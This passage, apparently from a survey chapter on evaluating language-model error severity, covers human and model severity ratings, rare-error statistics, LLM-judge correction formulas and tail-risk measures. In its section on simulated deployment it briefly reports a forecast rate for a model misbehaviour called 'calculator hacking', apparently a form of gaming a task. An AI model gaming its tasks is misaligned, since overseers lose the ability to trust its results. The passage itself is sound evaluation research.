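The comparisons determine the order of the criteria, but how much their weights differ depends on α. If a rubric has three criteria and the model always prefers the first to the other two and the second to the third, the method makes the first criterion α^(4/3) times as important as the third, which is 2.5 times if α is 2 and 19 times if α is 9. UtilityBench uses best-worst comparisons and bases the size of the weights on how consistently judges agree, which is no better a measure of harm.

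### Severity according to people and models

If language models are to rate severity on a large scale, their ratings should resemble those of people. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 university students in China to rate descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one wrong detail about a person: their age, their gender, the colour of their clothes or the type of clothes. Some participants' trials showed the picture and others only a correct description. Four language models rated the same material. For the trials without pictures, the table compares the score for each kind of error with the score for a wrong age:

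| Rater | Wrong colour | Wrong gender | Wrong type of clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 lower | 25 lower | 8 higher |
| GPT-4o | 1 higher | 8 lower | 9 higher |
| Doubao | 4 lower | 22 lower | 3 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 higher | 16 lower | 8 higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 higher | 13 lower | 11 higher |

People and models all gave the lowest scores to wrong genders. People also marked wrong colours down heavily, but three of the four models treated them as no worse than a wrong age. People's rankings also differed between studies, as the Dutch-led study from 2020 that Sun and colleagues were following up had found wrong colours to be the most serious of the four error types. Participants in both studies rated the quality of a description, but the severity of an error also depends on how the description is used. A wrong shirt colour matters far more in a police appeal than in a holiday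 album.

In a more recent test, Nguyen and Zang gave their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a definition of each severity level. Readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese rated about 85 single errors per language on the same five levels. The 10% of errors that the judge rated most severe contained 81% to 92% as much damage, by the readers' ratings, as the 10% that the readers rated most severe. The judge's ratings also depended on context. It gave a "v" in place of a "y" an average severity of 0.59 across the whole collection, but 0.25 in "strategicallv", close to the readers' 0.20.

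For whole passages, the severities added little. A simple error rate that ignores spaces, punctuation and capital letters had a rank correlation with readers' ratings of 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 for the severity-weighted rate. In English and Chinese, the weighted rate did better than the simple rate on pairs of transcriptions that the weighted rate and the ordinary error rate ranked in opposite orders. English readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71% of these pairs and with the simple rate on 58%. For Chinese the figures were 78% and 60%, and for Vietnamese the two rates did equally well. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend the simple rate for scoring a whole transcription, and the severities for deciding which errors a person should check first.

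## Estimating expected cost from a finite test

Once an evaluator has decided what each kind of error costs, they can estimate the expected cost by averaging the costs over a test set. Over many tests, these estimates average to the true expected cost, but a single estimate can be far less reliable than an error rate computed from the same answers.

### Rare errors that dominate the cost

Suppose a chatbot makes a minor error, which costs 1, in 5% of its answers, and a severe error, which costs 1,000, in one answer in 2,000. Its expected cost per answer is 0.05 × 1 + 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.55, and severe errors account for 0.50 of that. A test of 1,000 answers could turn out as follows:

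| Severe errors in the test | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.05 |
| One | 30% | 1.05 |
| Two or more | 9% | 2.05 or more |

No outcome of the test gives a cost estimate near 0.55. The true error rate is 5.05%, and the same test would nearly always estimate it at between 3.7% and 6.4%.

With the most likely outcome, the worse of two chatbots can also look better. A second chatbot that makes minor errors in 10% of its answers and never makes a severe one has an expected cost of 0.10, less than a fifth of the first one's. Yet the first chatbot would look twice as good in about 61% of tests.

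The *standard error*, the typical size of an estimate's random error, is the standard deviation of the individual costs divided by the square root of the number of answers. Here the standard deviation is 22, 40 times the mean, so getting the standard error down to a tenth of the expected cost takes about 165,000 answers. Estimating the error rate with the same relative precision takes about 1,900.

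### What a clean test rules out

If severe errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* answers without a severe error, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% at that confidence level takes 299 prompts without a failure.

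A test with no severe errors may prove little about expected cost. After 1,000 answers without a severe error, the severe-error rate could still be 0.3%. Multiplying that rate by the cost of a severe error adds 3 to the average cost per answer, 60 times as much as the minor errors add. Lowering this upper bound on cost from 3 to 0.05, the cost of the minor errors, takes 60,000 answers without a severe error. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly at that limit, one severe error in 20,000 answers, would pass such a test only 5% of the time. A chatbot with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time.

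Kaur also calculates how far a clean test, one with no harmful replies, should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability. After 520 clean prompts, the size of a widely used safety test called AdvBench, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. A few hundred prompts can therefore distinguish between such rates when harms are common, but not when they are rare.

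### Testing risky cases more often

An evaluator who knows where severe errors are likely can use a much smaller test. Suppose that all of the chatbot's severe errors come from the 2% of questions that concern drug doses, and that one in 40 answers to those questions contains a severe error. The evaluator can test 500 dose questions and 500 others, then weight the two average costs by 2% and 98%, just as one can use the real prevalence to calculate a classifier's expected cost. The test will contain about 12 severe errors, and the standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.14. A random sample would need about 25,000 answers to reach the same standard error.

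The saving depends on identifying the risky group correctly. If a tenth of the severe errors came from questions outside that group, the test would usually miss them, and its estimate would then be too low by 0.05 on average. About one test in 40 would include such an error, which would add nearly 2 to the estimate because each of the 500 ordinary answers represents many others.

*Importance sampling* gives each case its own chance of selection, based on a score that predicts failure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines it with fixed groups, which limit the effect of poorly calibrated scores.

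*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a program that learns where a model's failures are. The researchers took nine school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The program starts by sampling all versions equally, then samples more often from values that have produced failures. It weights each failure by the version's original sampling probability divided by its new one, so the estimate still applies to the original mix of versions. In the best case, this took 1/156 as many runs as uniform sampling for the same precision.

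The researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, the cases where an evaluator needs the most help. Their problems also had checkable answers and a short list of things to vary, which questions to a general chatbot lack.

### ERRORQUAKE

When severe errors are too rare to count, one could try to infer their rate from milder ones. Seismologists have a law for this. The number of earthquakes above a given magnitude falls by a constant factor with each step up the scale. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, applied the law to the mistakes of language models:

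log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*,

where *N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If *b* is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of them are severe.

Wang had a language model write 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Twenty-one open-weight models answered them. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and a third joined them if their scores differed by more than a point. A score of 1 means a detail is wrong but the answer is essentially correct. A score of 2 means a claim that a typical reader would rely on is wrong, such as the year of a major event. A score of 3 means the answer is built around a wrong claim, and a score of 4 means much of it is invented, such as a statute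 that does not exist.

The main finding is that models with similar error rates can have different values of *b*. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and values of *b* whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. That count uses "human-consensus" scores, and it drops to 31 with the judges' scores. Wang does not explain how people came to score so many answers. In the human study the paper describes, three raters scored 519 answers, about 35 from each of 15 models. Their averaged scores were reliable (0.85, where 1 is perfect) and gave values of *b* that ranked the models much as the judges' did, with a correlation of 0.89. But 35 answers per model are too few to estimate how often rare errors happen.

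In Wang's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of answers, but their values of *b* were 0.655 and 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are much more often severe. The counts from an earlier run with 4,000 questions do not support this. Both models made errors of 3 or higher at the same rate, about 4,260 per million answers, or roughly 17 answers each. Ministral made more errors of 2.5 or higher.

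Wang's program chooses the severity at which each model's fitted line starts. In the results for all 10,000 questions, it fitted the line to all 5,548 of DeepSeek's errors but only to the 231 of Ministral's that scored at least 2.5. If both lines start at 2.5, Wang's formula and the published rates give a *b* of 0.93 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, a gap of about one standard error. Larger models tend to have a lower *b* with the program's starting points (a rank correlation of −0.56), but a higher *b* when every line starts at 1.5 (+0.84).

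Wang tested extrapolation by fitting *b* to errors on easy questions and using it to predict how many answers to hard questions would score 3 or more. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the pass mark of 0.75 set in advance. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for four models and too low for the other 17. Wang's explanation is that models make more errors of every severity on hard questions, by a factor that cannot be estimated from easy questions. The fitted tails therefore do not support extrapolation, which would usually underestimate the danger.

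The plain counts are better supported. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of answers scoring 3 or more. Among models whose error rates are within five percentage points of each other, the largest gap in the paper's table of rates is 3.5-fold, not the order of magnitude the paper describes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had more success by extrapolating from a different quantity. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model produces a given harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled reply shows it. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that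 test prompts resemble real ones, whereas the easy questions in *ERRORQUAKE* did not resemble the hard ones. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, which for the severe errors in the example above would put the expected cost anywhere between 0.10 and 5.05.

### The grader's own errors

An LLM judge that marks answers as good or bad is a classifier, so it has a confusion matrix of its own. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true share of bad answers is π, the share it flags is

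*f* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for π gives

π = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of answers as bad. The true share of bad answers is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 59 are bad and the judge flags 53 of them, but it also flags 47 of the 941 good ones. The denominator is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is Peirce's first measure of Finley's forecasts. If it is zero, the judge flags good and bad answers equally often and no correction is possible.

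*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen's (1978) work on medical screening and adds a confidence interval. Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from answers that people have also graded, which adds a lot of uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad answers graded by people, the 5.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 11%, even if the judge has graded 10,000 answers. Most of this width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most answers are good. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mix of good and bad answers that people grade to suit the case. With 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, the interval narrows to about 2% to 10%.

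The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and have people grade a random sample of answers. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected estimate is more precise than one from such a sample. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% if half the answers are bad, 96% if 5% are bad, and 99.95% if one in 2,000 is bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, met the condition. For severe errors, then, a judge is more useful for finding answers that people should check than for estimating how often such errors occur.

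*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, works with any numerical score, including a cost. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference, human score minus judge score, on a small set that both have graded. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that extra judged answers make the estimate more precise without adding bias. But the small set has to contain the judge's costly mistakes. If severe errors occur in one answer in 2,000, a set of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

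Comparisons between models can go badly wrong if the judge is better at grading one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 when the judge graded Qwen and only 0.09 when it graded Gemma. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy:

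| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one correction for both models produced a much larger error than leaving the grades uncorrected. The last method correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

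Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the random variation between runs but not the systematic error (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). Corrections also go out of date when the judge model is updated. Sunkavalli (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters*, and strictness changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

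A judge's mistakes about severe errors distort the expected cost far more than the error rate. Suppose a judge catches every minor error of the chatbot in the example but only half of the severe ones, perhaps because invented facts can read as fluently as true ones. The measured error rate is 5.03% instead of 5.05%, but the measured cost is 0.30 instead of 0.55. If the judge instead catches every error but also labels one in every 1,000 good answers severe, the measured error rate rises only to 5.14%, but the measured cost rises to 1.50. An evaluator can remove these false alarms by having a person check every answer the judge calls severe. To find the missed errors, the evaluator has to check answers that the judge passed, and there the rule of three applies again.

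*ERRORQUAKE* shows how hard it is to check a grader for this purpose. In a pilot with 100 answers, its judges caught every answer that a human rater had scored at 3 or more, but the published percentages imply that there were only two. A judge that catches 22% of severe errors would catch both of them one time in 20. The judges also gave 3 or more to 7.1% of the answers that the rater had scored lower. In the 4,000-question run, they gave 3 or more to a smaller share of each of the 21 models' answers, so the correction formula would return a negative number of severe errors for every model. Either the pilot answers were unusually hard to grade or the pilot's false-alarm rate was a poor estimate, and in both cases the published rates per million cannot be treated as real frequencies.

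### Test prompts and real use

All of these calculations assume that the test questions, after any reweighting, resemble those that people will ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that benchmarks on climate change concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader and more practical knowledge. Designers of safety tests deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. This is a kind of oversampling, but usually nobody knows the weights that would undo it.

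OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same check on real replies. For the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the changes both methods could predict, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

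Expected cost needs the rates themselves, and these were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast, for a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, against a real figure of 35.2. If each case cost 1,000, the forecast would put the average cost per reply at 0.017 instead of 0.352. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, which may be fixable. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real figures, so any mistakes it makes in both would not show up in the comparison.

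### The mean and the worst cases

Some researchers object to using the average, even when it is estimated accurately. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that, because most of a model's output is harmless, an average may fail to capture the harm from the rare exceptions. Finance has two common alternatives, which *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies to AI. The *value at risk* at 95% is the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed. For the example chatbot, it is 1, and it would still be 1 if a severe error cost a million. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is 11 for the chatbot.

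Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue for expected shortfall in *SHARP* because rare failures can do irreversible harm. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three language models, two of them among the 11, score the replies. They report that averages hide large differences in the worst cases, but their table gives little support for this. Ranking the models by average and by expected shortfall gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both, swap second and third place. When correct answers cost nothing and no more than 5% of answers contain an error, the two rankings must agree, because the worst 5% include all the cost and the expected shortfall is exactly 20 times the mean.

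The objection is stronger when a single loss can be ruinous. Suppose one system costs a company $0.55 on every answer and another costs it $550,000 on one answer in a million. The averages are equal, but a company with reserves of $100,000 would not survive the second kind of loss. Defenders of expected utility reply that $550,000 understates the cost of that loss. Savage's theorem is about the average value of consequences, which need not be proportional to money. If a loss closes the company, its cost includes the value of everything the company would have gone on to do, so the second system has the higher expected cost. In the same way, the cost of a death should already reflect that it is irreversible.

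Expected shortfall can also lead to inconsistent choices. A certain loss of 70 has an expected shortfall of 70, while a 4% chance of losing 100 has an expected shortfall of 80, so someone who minimises expected shortfall would accept the certain loss, even though the gamble loses only 4 on average. Now suppose there is only a 5% chance that the choice will arise. Before the person knows whether it will, a plan to accept the certain loss still has an expected shortfall of 70, but a plan to gamble has an expected shortfall of 4. The same person would therefore plan to gamble and then change their mind if the choice arose. Someone who minimises expected cost would gamble in both cases.

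Under the expected-utility reply, the evaluator must still put a number on ruin or death. A limit on how often severe errors may happen is often easier to agree on, though any such limit implies such a number. A tail measure is also no easier to estimate than a mean. In the 61% of tests with no severe error, the chatbot's expected shortfall would be estimated at about 1 instead of 11.

Both kinds of measure usually score each answer separately, but a language model can give the same wrong dose to thousands of people in a day. A hospital that can treat ten poisoned patients may be unable to treat a thousand, so the harm grows faster than the number of errors. Expected utility can include this effect, which an average over separate answers misses, by assigning costs to the outcome of the whole deployment.
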